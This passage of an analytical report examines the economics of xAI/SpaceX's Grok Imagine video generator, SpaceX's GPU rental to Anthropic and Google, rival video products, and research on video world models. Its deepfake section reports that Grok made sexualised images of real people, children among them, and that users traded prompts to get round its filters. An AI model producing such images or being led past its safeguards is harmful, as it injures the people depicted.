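More importantly, most of Grok Imagine's output did not sell at the developer price. In January, people using xAI's own apps and X made nearly all the clips, and they paid a monthly fee or nothing. SpaceX's accounts give a loose upper limit on what those clips could have earned. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SpaceX's AI segment had revenue of $2.56 billion in the second quarter, of which $1.6 billion came from cloud contracts. The remaining $960 million or so included Grok subscriptions, advertising on X and all other revenue.

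If Grok Imagine had earned all of that while still making 41 million six-second clips a day, as it did in January, each second would have brought in about 4 cents. The real figure was probably much lower, since X and the chatbot must have earned a good part of the money, though the March restriction on free users had probably reduced the number of clips, which would raise it. At 1 cent a second, a GPU would need to produce 1,150 seconds of video an hour to match Google's rent, more than it could make even in the table's most favourable row.

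So the developer service may have been a good use of chips while the consumer service was a poor one. That would be a reason to raise prices or limit subscribers' clips before giving up on new models.

### How Musk's March and August statements fit together

Musk's March claim of a positive gross margin is consistent with his August rule on revenue per GPU, because gross margin leaves out opportunity cost. Google's rent shows how large that cost can be.

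If a subscriber pays $30 a month and makes 200 clips, each needing two minutes of GPU time, the clips take 6.7 GPU-hours. At a cost to SpaceX of $2 an hour, serving this person costs about $13, which leaves a profit of $17 and a gross margin of 56 percent. At Google's rate, the same hours would rent for about $77, so SpaceX would make a profit of $64 by renting them out instead, assuming that a tenant is waiting for them.

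Assuming a GPU costs $2 an hour, video priced at 7 cents a second makes a gross profit once the GPU sells about 29 seconds an hour. Between 29 and 164 seconds, Grok Imagine would make a gross profit but still earn less than Google pays in rent. That range is wide enough that the exact cost matters little.

To check the March claim, an outsider would need Grok Imagine's revenue for that month, including its share of subscriptions, and the cost of all the GPU time it used.

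Applying the August standard to Grok Imagine requires knowing its revenue per GPU-hour, the type of chip it used, and what a tenant or a coding customer would have paid for the same hours. SpaceX does not appear to have published any of this, and Musk's statements alone do not show that video was the worst use of the company's chips.

### What a GPU earns from coding

The same calculation works for coding tools, with tokens in place of seconds. If SpaceX sold tokens at $5 per million, it would have to sell 2.3 million an hour from each GPU, or about 640 a second, to match Google's rent. The server that Luo and colleagues tested produced 48 tokens a second for a single user on two GPUs, or 24 per GPU. Each GPU would need to produce about 27 times that much. This is achievable because text models can serve many people at once, but only with enough customers.

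Cursor brought SpaceX $608 million in revenue in the 48 days between the purchase and the end of September. As a rough comparison, that sum would rent about 46,000 GPUs for the same period at Google's rate. If SpaceX used fewer GPUs than that to run Cursor, it earned more revenue per GPU from Cursor than from rental.

It very likely used fewer GPUs, because many of Cursor's customers use other companies' models. If half of Cursor's revenue went to those companies, the break-even number would fall to 23,000 GPUs. SpaceX has not published these payments or the number of GPUs.

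Anthropic's accounts are more informative, because Anthropic sells coding tools and rents some of the chips in question. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company spent 58 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter. That is about $1.72 of revenue for each dollar spent on computing, so at the same ratio a GPU rented for $11.50 an hour supports nearly $20 of sales an hour.

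An additional GPU may be worth less than the average one. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's spending on computing rose by $4.3 billion and its revenue by $5.4 billion, so each extra dollar of spending came with only about $1.26 of extra revenue. Part of the spending goes to training models that will earn money later, and not all of the revenue comes from coding.

These figures explain why Anthropic is willing to pay SpaceX so much. They also suggest that a GPU earns more running a leading model than being rented out. To match Google's rent, Grok would need to earn about 58 percent of Anthropic's average revenue per GPU. It may be able to do that, but SpaceX would have to earn more than the rent to also pay for engineers and salespeople.

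For now, the evidence for renting out SpaceX's chips is stronger than the evidence for using them for video or coding. The case for coding depends on what Grok might earn later.

### SpaceX's third-quarter results

SpaceX's AI segment brought in $7.56 billion, or 52 percent, of the company's $14.575 billion in third-quarter revenue. The segment includes Grok, X and Cursor as well as rental (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

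SpaceX made less than half of its third-quarter revenue by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google. Without Cursor's $608 million, the segment brought in $6.95 billion, or just under 48 percent of the company's revenue, and that still includes Grok subscriptions and advertising on X. Some coverage has treated the whole segment as rental income. The summary at the top of Udinmwen's article, for example, claims that renting to the two companies brings in more than half of SpaceX's money.

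A better estimate of rental's share of SpaceX's revenue is about 41 percent. If Grok, X and the segment's other businesses earned the same $960 million as in the second quarter, rental brought in about $6 billion. Most of that came from Anthropic. SpaceX disclosed that an unnamed "Customer B" supplied 34.5 percent of its revenue, about $5.03 billion, and Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*).

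On this estimate, Google and any smaller tenants paid a little under $1 billion. That is consistent with SpaceX's filing, in which only two customers each supplied more than 10 percent of revenue. Google was probably not one of them, since the other was probably the US government, according to Yang in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光*. If so, Google paid less than 10 percent, or $1.46 billion, in the quarter, as expected while it was still on the reduced fee.

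The claim could become true in December. With both customers paying the full rate, rental would bring in about $4 billion a month. If SpaceX's other businesses kept earning at their third-quarter pace and Cursor contributed for the whole period, rental would make up about 57 percent of revenue.

High revenue has not yet produced high profit. The AI segment made its first operating profit in the third quarter, but the profit must have been small unless the rocket business lost a lot of money. SpaceX's operating income was $2.79 billion, and $2.37 billion of that came from the segment that includes Starlink. That leaves about $420 million for AI and rockets together.

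SpaceX also spent $16.4 billion on equipment and buildings for AI in the quarter, more than twice the segment's revenue, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). But a GPU that SpaceX already owns costs it about the same whoever uses it, so revenue per GPU is still a reasonable way to compare rental with video.

### Salaries compared with chips

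The layoffs saved little in wages by comparison. If the 60 people earned $250,000 each, their salaries totaled $15 million a year. Google pays that much in about 12 hours. The same sum would rent about 150 GPUs for a year at Google's rate, or about 325 at Anthropic's June rate.

The real payroll may have been much larger, since AI researchers often receive much of their pay in shares. At $1 million a person, the team would have cost as much as renting about 600 GPUs.

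Even that is a small number for a group that trains video models. If the team used 1,000 GPUs for training and experiments, SpaceX could rent them to Google for about $100 million a year, nearly seven times the $15 million in salaries. SpaceX is therefore unlikely to have made the cut to save money on staff. It could plausibly have wanted to free chips, although the team's share was already shrinking.

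No report has shown that chips from Grok Imagine went to Anthropic or Google, though the timing would fit. Anthropic paid an average of about $1.68 billion a month in the third quarter, and SpaceX had to deliver enough capacity by December to justify $3.1 billion. But SpaceX was also installing new chips. It had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity by the middle of the year, up from 0.4 a year earlier, so it may have met the deadline without taking chips from video. The Imagine team's chips could equally have gone to training Grok.

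### What happens if the tenants leave

All the known rental contracts could end by late May 2027. At full rates, Anthropic and Google will pay about $12 billion a quarter, nearly as much as SpaceX's entire revenue for the third quarter. SpaceX's accounts suggest that little of this income is certain. The cloud contracts it signed in the second quarter were worth about $75 billion if they ran to 2029, but it reported only $14.1 billion in contracted sales, probably because that figure covers only the months before the customers could leave.

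Anthropic has a financial reason to stop renting from SpaceX. In the third quarter it rented $5 billion of computing power on short-term contracts, at prices well above those of its long-term ones, and it blamed the short-term contracts for part of its operating loss. It intends to replace them with cheaper long-term supply, and Cape Fear Advisors expects it to drop SpaceX's contracts first. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company also plans to set up its own data centres.

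Anthropic probably can't leave SpaceX as soon as the contracts allow. Many of its other suppliers still need financing or buildings, and Anthropic expects to pay for nearly all of that conditional capacity after September 2027. Musk has said that lenders have almost stopped funding companies that depend on AI data centres alone. SpaceX competes with those companies, so he has an interest in saying this, but if he is right, Anthropic may need SpaceX for longer.

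SpaceX has played down the danger, telling the US securities regulator in June that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* supports part of that argument: if a rival will rent the servers that train Grok, they are valuable whether or not Grok succeeds. While chips are scarce, SpaceX should easily find a new tenant for a few thousand GPUs, but finding one for several hundred thousand at the same price would be much harder, especially if other data centres were also losing customers.

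The risk matters less to the choice between video and rental than it might seem. Suppose a GPU has an even chance of standing idle for three months of the year while SpaceX looks for a new tenant. The expected rent falls by an eighth, from $11.50 to about $10 an hour, and the break-even point for video falls from 164 seconds to about 144. If rents halved, the break-even point would drop to 82 seconds.

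The danger is greater for the company as a whole, because it is borrowing heavily to build data centres and its tenants can leave long before it has paid for the buildings. Analysts expect its debt to rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029, according to figures Gerut cites. The analyst Craig Moffett argues that the expansion needs customers outside the technology industry, and SpaceX's filing does not show how much revenue the company gets from them.

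Revenue per GPU also doesn't reflect that renting chips to competitors can help them, while using the chips to make videos for X users does not. Ehsan points out that Anthropic and Google can use the chips they rent to extend their lead over Grok.

SpaceX can also cancel, and Musk wrote in May that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's". If Grok Build or another product starts to earn more than the rent, SpaceX can take its chips back within about three months of giving notice. This makes rental a sensible use of GPUs while the company tries to catch up. The short notice period does less to justify disbanding the Imagine team, because hiring and training a new one would probably take much longer than 90 days.

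## Rival video products and the law on generated images

Grok Imagine was among the leading video generators in the spring of 2026. By November, its Chinese rivals could make longer clips, and its latest video model dated from June. It also faced investigations and lawsuits over sexual images of real people. Most of its competitors had avoided such cases by refusing to make those images.

### Grok Imagine's position in late 2026

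It is unclear where Grok Imagine stood on public rankings in the autumn against ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0 and the current models from Google and Runway. Its good results from the spring are weak evidence of its autumn position, because Kling 4.0 came out months later.

The votes behind such rankings are blind: visitors compare two clips made from the same prompt without knowing which model made which. After many votes, the site turns the wins and losses into a rating for each model. In a common version, borrowed from chess,

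chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win 64 percent of the votes between them. With a 10-point lead, it should win only 51.4 percent, and it would take about 5,000 direct votes to be reasonably sure that the lead was real. Several models near the top of a list can therefore be practically equal.

The votes also leave out much of what a customer pays for. Visitors usually judge a few seconds of video made from a single prompt, so the rating is little evidence of whether a character keeps the same face through thirty shots. It also doesn't account for price, waiting time or control, such as the ability to change one object without regenerating the whole clip. Control probably matters more to a studio than a slightly prettier picture.

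Grok Imagine had fallen behind its rivals on published specifications. Its clips lasted 15 seconds at up to 1080p. Kling 4.0, which opened to all users on 15 October, makes clips of up to 30 seconds in 4K, and Seedance also reaches 30 seconds, according to DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏*. Yicai's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026) reports that Kling users can set several frames in advance and have the model fill in the movement between them. Kling also offers a faster, cheaper version for short dramas and advertisements, which puts it close to the low-cost position Grok Imagine had held.

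Catching up would have taken a lot of computing power. A 30-second 4K clip has about eight times as many tokens as a 15-second 1080p clip, so a diffusion model like Wan would have 64 times as many pairs of tokens to compare. Kling may avoid most of that work by generating a smaller video and enlarging it, but the Imagine team would still have needed more computing power to compete, and SpaceX was giving it less. Imagine seems to have been a strong product that had started to fall behind, partly because SpaceX had already begun to withdraw support.

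### What rivals earn from video

Kling provides the best public evidence on whether AI video can make money, because its parent, the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, publishes accounts. Kling's revenue was more than 850 million yuan (about $127 million) in the second quarter, over three times what it was a year earlier. DoNews reports that brokers expected roughly the same revenue in the third quarter, which would mean growth had stalled.

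National Business Daily's *快手三季报B面* (2026) reports that Kuaishou's chief executive, Cheng Yixiao, told analysts in November that Kling's sales had risen since the full launch of version 4.0. The launch came after the third quarter ended, so this does not contradict the brokers. Kling's revenue comes from companies using its API and from professional creators' subscriptions. Kuaishou's Wanqing business also grew by nearly 90 percent, which some coverage credits to Kling. Yicai describes Wanqing as a separate platform for running AI models, so its growth is not evidence about video.

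Kuaishou does not appear to report a profit or loss for Kling. The group as a whole lost 960 million yuan ($144 million) in the third quarter, after a profit of 4.5 billion yuan a year earlier, and its shares fell 11.3 percent the day after it reported the results, according to Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss*. Falling income from advertising and live streaming explains part of the loss. Research spending also rose by about 1.5 billion yuan, almost all of it for training AI models and for computing power, according to DoNews. That increase was larger than the revenue brokers expected from Kling, although Kuaishou trains other models too.

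Kuaishou is nevertheless expanding. It plans capital spending of 26 billion yuan in 2026, up from about 11 billion in 2025, mainly on computing power for Kling and its other large models. Kling also raised $3 billion in a deal that closed on 30 October and left Kuaishou with about 68 percent. The new investors can own at most the other 32 percent, so they valued Kling at no less than $9.4 billion, or about 18 times its annualized second-quarter revenue. They evidently expect video to become a much bigger business, but their investment does not show that Kling makes a profit today.

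Kling's revenue of $127 million a quarter would rent only about 5,000 of SpaceX's GPUs at the price Google pays, or about 11,000 at Anthropic's June price. Kling probably needs more chips than that, in which case it earns less per GPU than SpaceX gets from its customers. A tenth of Kuaishou's planned capital spending of about $3.9 billion would buy 7,800 GPUs, assuming $50,000 for each chip and its share of the server. The comparison is rough because Kling may use different chips and Chinese prices may be lower.

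Kling's costs may soon be easier to judge because it will be renting some of its chips. National Business Daily reports that Kuaishou told analysts it had made most of the year's capital spending in the first half and would meet more of Kling's later computing needs by leasing. If Kuaishou ever published Kling's accounts separately, readers could see whether its video revenue covers the rent.

ByteDance and Google can fund their video products from much larger businesses. ByteDance plans about 200 billion yuan of capital spending a year, nearly eight times Kuaishou's figure. DoNews puts Seedance's penetration of the Chinese short-drama industry at close to 95 percent but doesn't say how it measured this. Studios often use several tools, so rivals may reach more than the remaining 5 percent. Neither ByteDance nor Google seems to publish what it earns from generated video, and both could run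 it at a loss for years to attract customers to their other services.

Runway would be a fairer test, since it specialises in video and has no social network or search engine to fund it. But it is a private company, and no published accounts seem to show whether it is profitable. So there is good evidence that people will pay for AI video, but none yet that a specialist has made a profit from it. Video revenue is also small compared with revenue from coding tools. Kling's revenue for a quarter was about a fifth of what Cursor brought SpaceX in seven weeks.

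### The deepfake affair

Some of Grok Imagine's early popularity may have come from making pictures that rival companies did not allow. xAI's January count of 1.245 billion videos covers roughly the weeks of the scandal. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the company removed standard safeguards and advertised a "spicy mode" to win users for a "lagging product". His allegation concerns Grok as a whole, but it is a reason not to treat the January figures purely as a measure of quality.

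Grok's image generation and editing became available to all users in December 2025, according to Virginia's complaint, as described in Rankin's Associated Press article *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026). People soon found that they could turn an ordinary photograph from the internet into a realistic picture of the same person undressed or in a sexual pose with a short instruction. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists celebrities and politicians among the victims. Others were private individuals, and some were children.

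The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated the scale from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had produced over 11 days. Its figure of 23,000 images of children implies that only about 100 images in the sample appeared to show children. With a sample that small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000, even before allowing for errors in judging age. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 child abuse images, which is firmer than the method allows. Many images that look sexual to a researcher may also fall short of the legal definition, but the scale was very large on any reading of the sample.

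Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. The company first stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images. Virginia says this "simply made that generation profitable", because subscribers could still do both. X then announced that it would prevent users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, called this a "welcome development" on 15 January but kept its investigation open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

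Virginia alleges that even after those limits, people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website, and that the company was slow to act when users openly traded prompts for getting round the filters. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated material still on the platform.

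Virginia also points to the system prompt, the standing instructions the company gives its model. In it, the company told Grok to "assume good intent" and wrote that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" and that it tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It says it acts against users' accounts and notifies the police.

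### Investigations and lawsuits

None of the main cases over the affair appears to have led to a fine or a judgment by early December.

| Where | Case | Position in early December 2026 | Penalty available or sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Investigation of X under the Digital Services Act | Undecided | Up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover |
| United Kingdom | Ofcom investigation of X | Open, with no findings | Up to £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
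| Virginia and Oregon | Consumer protection lawsuits | Filed on 23 November | In Virginia, $2,500 for each wilful violation, plus any gains |
| New Mexico | Consumer protection lawsuit | Filed on 1 December | $5,000 for each wilful violation, plus profits |

The EU case depends on whether X properly assessed the risks of its service, as the Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms. X has published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". In Vergnolle's view, Grok is either part of X or a system closely related to it, so X had no right to leave it out. The European Commission has not yet said whether it agrees. The duty to assess risk would be much weaker if X could choose which products to include.

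The British regulator Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X on 14 October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that accounts without age checks could sometimes reach pornography on X. X fixed the fault, which Ofcom did not connect directly with Grok. Ofcom then set aside the question of whether X had broken its duties to protect children from harmful content, without clearing X, to concentrate on illegal content such as intimate images made without consent. It planned another update before the end of the year. If Ofcom finds grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue provisional findings and let X respond before it decides. The UK's data protection regulator has opened its own investigation, according to CMS.

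British law treats an AI image posted on X like any other post. A standalone chatbot can fall outside the Online Safety Act only if its users cannot interact with one another, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot produce pornography, according to Katten's *Ofcom’s Investigations into AI Platforms*. Moving image generation from X to a separate Grok app would therefore probably not take it outside the Act if the app could still make explicit pictures.

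New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed the newest lawsuit, an 83-page complaint against Musk personally, SpaceX, SpaceX Super Intelligence and several related companies. Willis (2026) reports in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* that some of the Grok images depict children from the state. The complaint counts dozens of sexualised images of New Mexicans. It also alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned the company and that managers dismissed or ignored them, according to Faisal (2026) in *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*.

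The state cases could cost very different amounts depending on what the courts count as a violation. At $2,500 each, ten thousand violations would cost $25 million, which is less than Google pays SpaceX in rent in a day, while a million violations would cost $2.5 billion.

No published account of the layoffs seems to cite legal trouble as a reason, and the facts fit that explanation poorly. The three state lawsuits came after the cuts. A company trying to limit its legal exposure would also have more reason to close the tool, or at least its photo editing, than to lay off its developers and leave it open. The legal burden may have made Grok Imagine a less attractive investment, but that is speculation.

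### The EU ban on nudification tools

On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms the date. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). If the fine is based on SpaceX's turnover and third-quarter revenue is typical, the maximum would be about $4 billion. That is slightly more than a year's revenue from its AI segment, excluding cloud contracts, at the second-quarter rate. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but the possible fine is large compared with what Grok Imagine is likely to earn.

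Apps built to undress people fall under the ban automatically. The rule for a general image tool is more complicated, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets it out. A provider may not offer such a tool in the EU if both of these are true:

- Users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the banned material from it without significant technical changes.
- The tool lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

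A model's ability to draw naked bodies is not illegal in itself, and a single failure does not automatically mean that a tool breaks the law. The provider has to show that its safeguards match the state of the art and work against known ways of getting around them. After January 2026, SpaceX could hardly argue that nobody foresaw this kind of misuse of Grok. Any case against Grok Imagine would probably depend on the quality of its safeguards.

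The ban on images made without consent covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity. The regulation excludes cartoons, as well as realistic pictures of partly undressed people whose intimate parts are covered. Many of the January pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear and would fall outside this part of the ban, though other laws may still apply to them. For sexual material involving children, the regulation uses the separate definitions in EU child protection law, and consent is irrelevant.

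Organisations that use an image tool in their work break the ban only if they use it to make the forbidden material. An advertising agency that used Grok Imagine for ordinary advertisements would not be liable for the tool's weak filters.

A less noticed rule that took effect the same day requires providers whose generators were already on the EU market before 2 August 2026 to mark the output as AI-generated in a form that software can read. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover.

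It is too early to know how strictly regulators will enforce any of this. A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Regulators often find it harder to act against those sites than against SpaceX, which has customers and revenue in Europe that they can threaten. Vergnolle doubts that more rules will help if the Commission doesn't first enforce the ones it already had.

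### Safeguards with a small crew

The accounts of the layoffs do not explain who ran Grok Imagine's filters or handled reports of abuse, so the layoffs' effect on safety can only be inferred. The Imagine team may have had little to do with either task. Vergnolle notes that internal documents reportedly showed Grok's whole safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the product was approaching 84 million monthly users. If safety staff worked separately from the Imagine team, they may all still have their jobs. X also has its own moderators, who deal with images once people post them.

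The legal duties are the same whatever the size of the team, and somebody at SpaceX has to keep meeting them for as long as the tool stays open. The EU rules require a provider to correct misuse as it comes to light, including new ways round the filters, so a filter that was adequate in November may no longer be enough by March. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in September that they had only weeks to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

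Engineers who cannot build video models can still add or adjust some of the safeguards listed in the EU regulation, because these do not change the model itself. They include filters on prompts and finished images, limits on use, detection of abusive accounts and a way for victims to report pictures. Two others, removing harmful images from the training data and training the model to refuse, do require changing the model. A maintenance crew would probably struggle with those and would have to ask the main Grok team for help.

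Stopping development also helps safety, because every new feature gives users something else to misuse, as the December 2025 editing tool did, and a model that stays the same is easier to test. The move into the main Grok assistant could help too, if one set of filters now covers both. But people who want forbidden images can keep looking for gaps in a model that no longer changes, and share the ones they find.

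A small team might find it simplest to block all editing of photos of real people. That would prevent much of the abuse and reduce the need to judge each request. But it would also remove a feature that paying customers use for harmless pictures of themselves and their families, and it would not stop someone from describing a celebrity in a text prompt.

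## Whether an AI company needs its own video generator

When Musk wrote in March that AGI needs "video understanding and generation", he treated two abilities as one. A model that understands video can detect in warehouse footage that a box has fallen, while one that generates video can show what the fall would look like. Expanding Grok Imagine added a consumer product, which lets subscribers make clips of whatever they like and requires spending on chips and filters.

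A company can work on understanding video, generating it, or selling clips without doing all three. OpenAI, for example, stopped selling Sora but kept its researchers working on simulation for robots. So even if AGI has to understand video, SpaceX needs Grok Imagine only if learning to generate video teaches a model something it could not easily learn another way, and if selling clips helps that research.

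### What video generators learn about the world

A world model predicts how a scene will change, including how it will respond to an action. A robot with a good world model could simulate several ways of lifting a full glass and reject those that spill before moving its arm. Video generators are a natural starting point for building one because they can continue a scene from a single picture. According to *PhysQ2QBench* (2026), they already serve as world models and supply training data for AI systems that control robots.

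Some generators can also solve problems that nobody trained them to solve. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and an instruction, then checked whether the video followed the instruction. They generated 18,384 videos across 62 tasks they judged by eye and seven they measured. In one task, a red circle had to slide through a maze to a green one without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 78 percent of 5-by-5 mazes at least once in ten tries, compared with 14 percent for Veo 2, released a few months earlier.

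Counting the best of ten tries is generous, because a robot would have to know which try was right. Google's service also uses a language model to rewrite each prompt, and the researchers think this model, not Veo, probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They confirmed that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that can read images, could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone. But when given the mazes as text, it did better than Veo 3 on small ones and fell behind only on 9-by-9 ones. Generating video is therefore not always the best way to solve a spatial problem.

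Newer generators can also learn from examples in the prompt, as language models do. Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (*Video models are in-context learners*, 2026) asked Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 to change the colours of a picture by an exact rule. With only a written description of the rule, it did no better than leaving the picture unchanged. Adding a single example reduced the error in 31 of the 32 prompt layouts tested. Examples also helped ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 on many other tasks. Both models gained less consistently on reasoning problems, however, and specialised models still do better.

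*Gen4U* (King, Mahendran and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for Musk's view. It used Veo 3 to interpret videos instead of making them. The researchers added noise to a clip, ran it through the model once, and used a small added network to turn the numbers in the model's middle layers into an answer. Without any change to Veo 3, the system set a new record on Something-Something V2, a test of recognising what people are doing with objects. It also did well at estimating depth and the camera's position. Earlier generators had captured the geometry of a scene but not much of its meaning, so generators seem to learn more about what is happening as they improve.

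All three studies come from Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells Veo. They show that a good generator contains a lot of knowledge about scenes, but not that a model must learn to generate to acquire that knowledge. Researchers can test whether it must by training similar models with and without generation.

### Whether learning to generate improves understanding

Most of these comparisons use images, which take less computing power to generate than video, and the results are mixed. *UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models, comparing "unified" models, which both understand and generate images, with the understanding-only models they were built from. The unified models generally did worse, and usually did worse still when asked to draw a picture before answering. But they did better on spatial problems, visual illusions and puzzles with several rounds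 of reasoning.

That comparison could be unfair to generation, because adding it to a finished model may damage what the model has already learned. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers at Meta controlled the training themselves, keeping the amount of image-understanding data fixed while adding up to four times as much image-generation data. Understanding scores moved up and down slightly with no clear trend.

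A more detailed test did find that learning to generate pictures had given models useful knowledge that the usual scores did not show. The Meta researchers let some models see a particular colour or shape only during this training. These models could not answer questions about it at first, but they learned to answer them much faster than models that had never seen it.

The same researchers found that models that learned to generate video or realistic photographs alongside text became slightly worse at predicting text, because the tasks had to share the same parameters. This matters to a company trying to catch up in coding. The experiments used small models, though, and a larger one might have enough parameters for both.

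The order of training can make a difference. *OmniTaskonomy* (Ge, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave models shuffled views of a picture at different zoom levels and had them either generate the views in the right order or state the order in words. After 100,000 examples of generating the views, a model needed only 1,000 written examples to do about as well as one trained on 10,000 written examples alone. Mixing the two kinds of examples from the start gave no such steady gain. The benefits also depended on the task. Learning to draw depth maps helped with judging distances, and learning to point at objects helped with counting.

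The benefit of training one model to both understand and generate pictures also depends on the model's design. In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) call this benefit "conditional rather than automatic". When one network did everything, training on both tasks improved understanding but made the pictures worse. When they moved all the visual work into a separate branch, the opposite happened. Both abilities did well when only the picture being generated had its own branch.

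A model may not need to generate finished pictures to get better at understanding images. In *UMM-JEPA*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the internal representations it uses to understand an image, and only afterwards added the ability to produce pixels. The model averaged 51.71 on 16 visual tests, against 46.36 for one trained only to understand, and predicting representations helped understanding more than conventional image generation did. If the same is true of video, SpaceX could get much of the benefit by training Grok to predict what happens next in a scene, without having to generate video that looks good enough to sell.

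There is little direct evidence on whether learning to generate video helps a model understand it. In *PixelUMM* (2026), a model's scores on four video-understanding tests rose by 0.89 to 3.49 points after training that included generating and editing video. The training also included understanding tasks, which could explain some or all of the gain.

The research supports a weaker claim than Musk's. Learning to generate can help a model with space, shape and movement if its developers choose the right tasks and design. Nobody seems to have shown that this is the only way for a model to learn these things.

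### Physical errors in generated video

A robot that plans with a video model needs the predicted motion to be right as well as realistic. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, tested this with pairs of objects. For example, two blocks of different mass slide down identical ramps. They should reach the bottom together, because mass does not affect their acceleration. A generated video of one block can look convincing, and the error appears only when the second block arrives at a different time. For arrival times t₁ and t₂, the score is

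1 − |t₁ − t₂| / (t₁ + t₂)

so a perfect match scores 1. None of the six generators they tested, including Veo 3.1 and Gemini Omni, scored above 0.42 overall, although all scored around 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality. A pair of blocks would score 0.42 if one took nearly four times as long as the other. Larger models were no more accurate than smaller ones.

Tests of other kinds of physics give similar results. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured 1,280 videos of experiments with pendulums, mirrors, melting ice, magnets and other objects. The best of eight models scored 57.76 out of 100. In *Physion-Eval* (Du, Zou and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed scenes that depend heavily on physics and found at least one visible error in 83.3 percent of videos shot from an observer's viewpoint and 93.5 percent of first-person ones. The first-person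 result is more worrying for robots, which usually see through their own cameras.

Models can also violate physics to reach the ending a user asked for. *VGI-Bench* (2026) includes a video in which someone tilts a laptop and the cup on its lid stays in place. Such a video could mislead a robot about which actions are safe.

Current models that interpret video are also weak at physics, so these failures do not show that companies should give up generation and train models only to understand video. Thozhiyoor and colleagues also asked four interpreting models to spot physical violations. The best was right 67 percent of the time, and most scored close to chance. The jump from Veo 2 to Veo 3 on mazes also suggests that generators can improve quickly.

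Selling clips to consumers can help the research mainly by bringing in money, and it probably does little to correct the errors. Grok Imagine made about four versions for each request, so SpaceX could learn which ones people preferred. But the gap between the visual and physical scores suggests that a model's clips can become more attractive without becoming more accurate. A robot's world model also needs footage with a record of the action that caused each movement, which X users' prompts do not supply.

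Anthropic is further evidence that an AI company doesn't need its own video generator. It does not appear to sell one, yet it is ahead of SpaceX in coding. This shows that SpaceX can try to catch up in coding, its most urgent market, without leading in video. It doesn't refute Musk's claim about AGI, because writing code requires little knowledge of how objects move.

### Buying images, music and video from other companies

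On 7 October, five weeks before the layoffs became public, Musk wrote that SpaceX would choose "the best back end model for any given task". He named three models from other companies, Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno. Midjourney is best known for images, and Suno makes music. Musk named no supplier specifically for video, but he left room for "other leading APIs". Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, noted that he did not explain which jobs would go to which model.

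SpaceX had released its own Image 2.0 only two months earlier, so Musk was apparently willing to use a competitor's image model even while the Imagine team still existed. SpaceX had relied on a competitor even more for text. An employee said that every Grok Bot was running on Claude Opus 5.5, and 송 (2026) reported the statement the next day in *머스크 그록 봇, 모든 봇을 경쟁사 클로드 오푸스 5.5로 구동…미드저니·Suno도 거명*.

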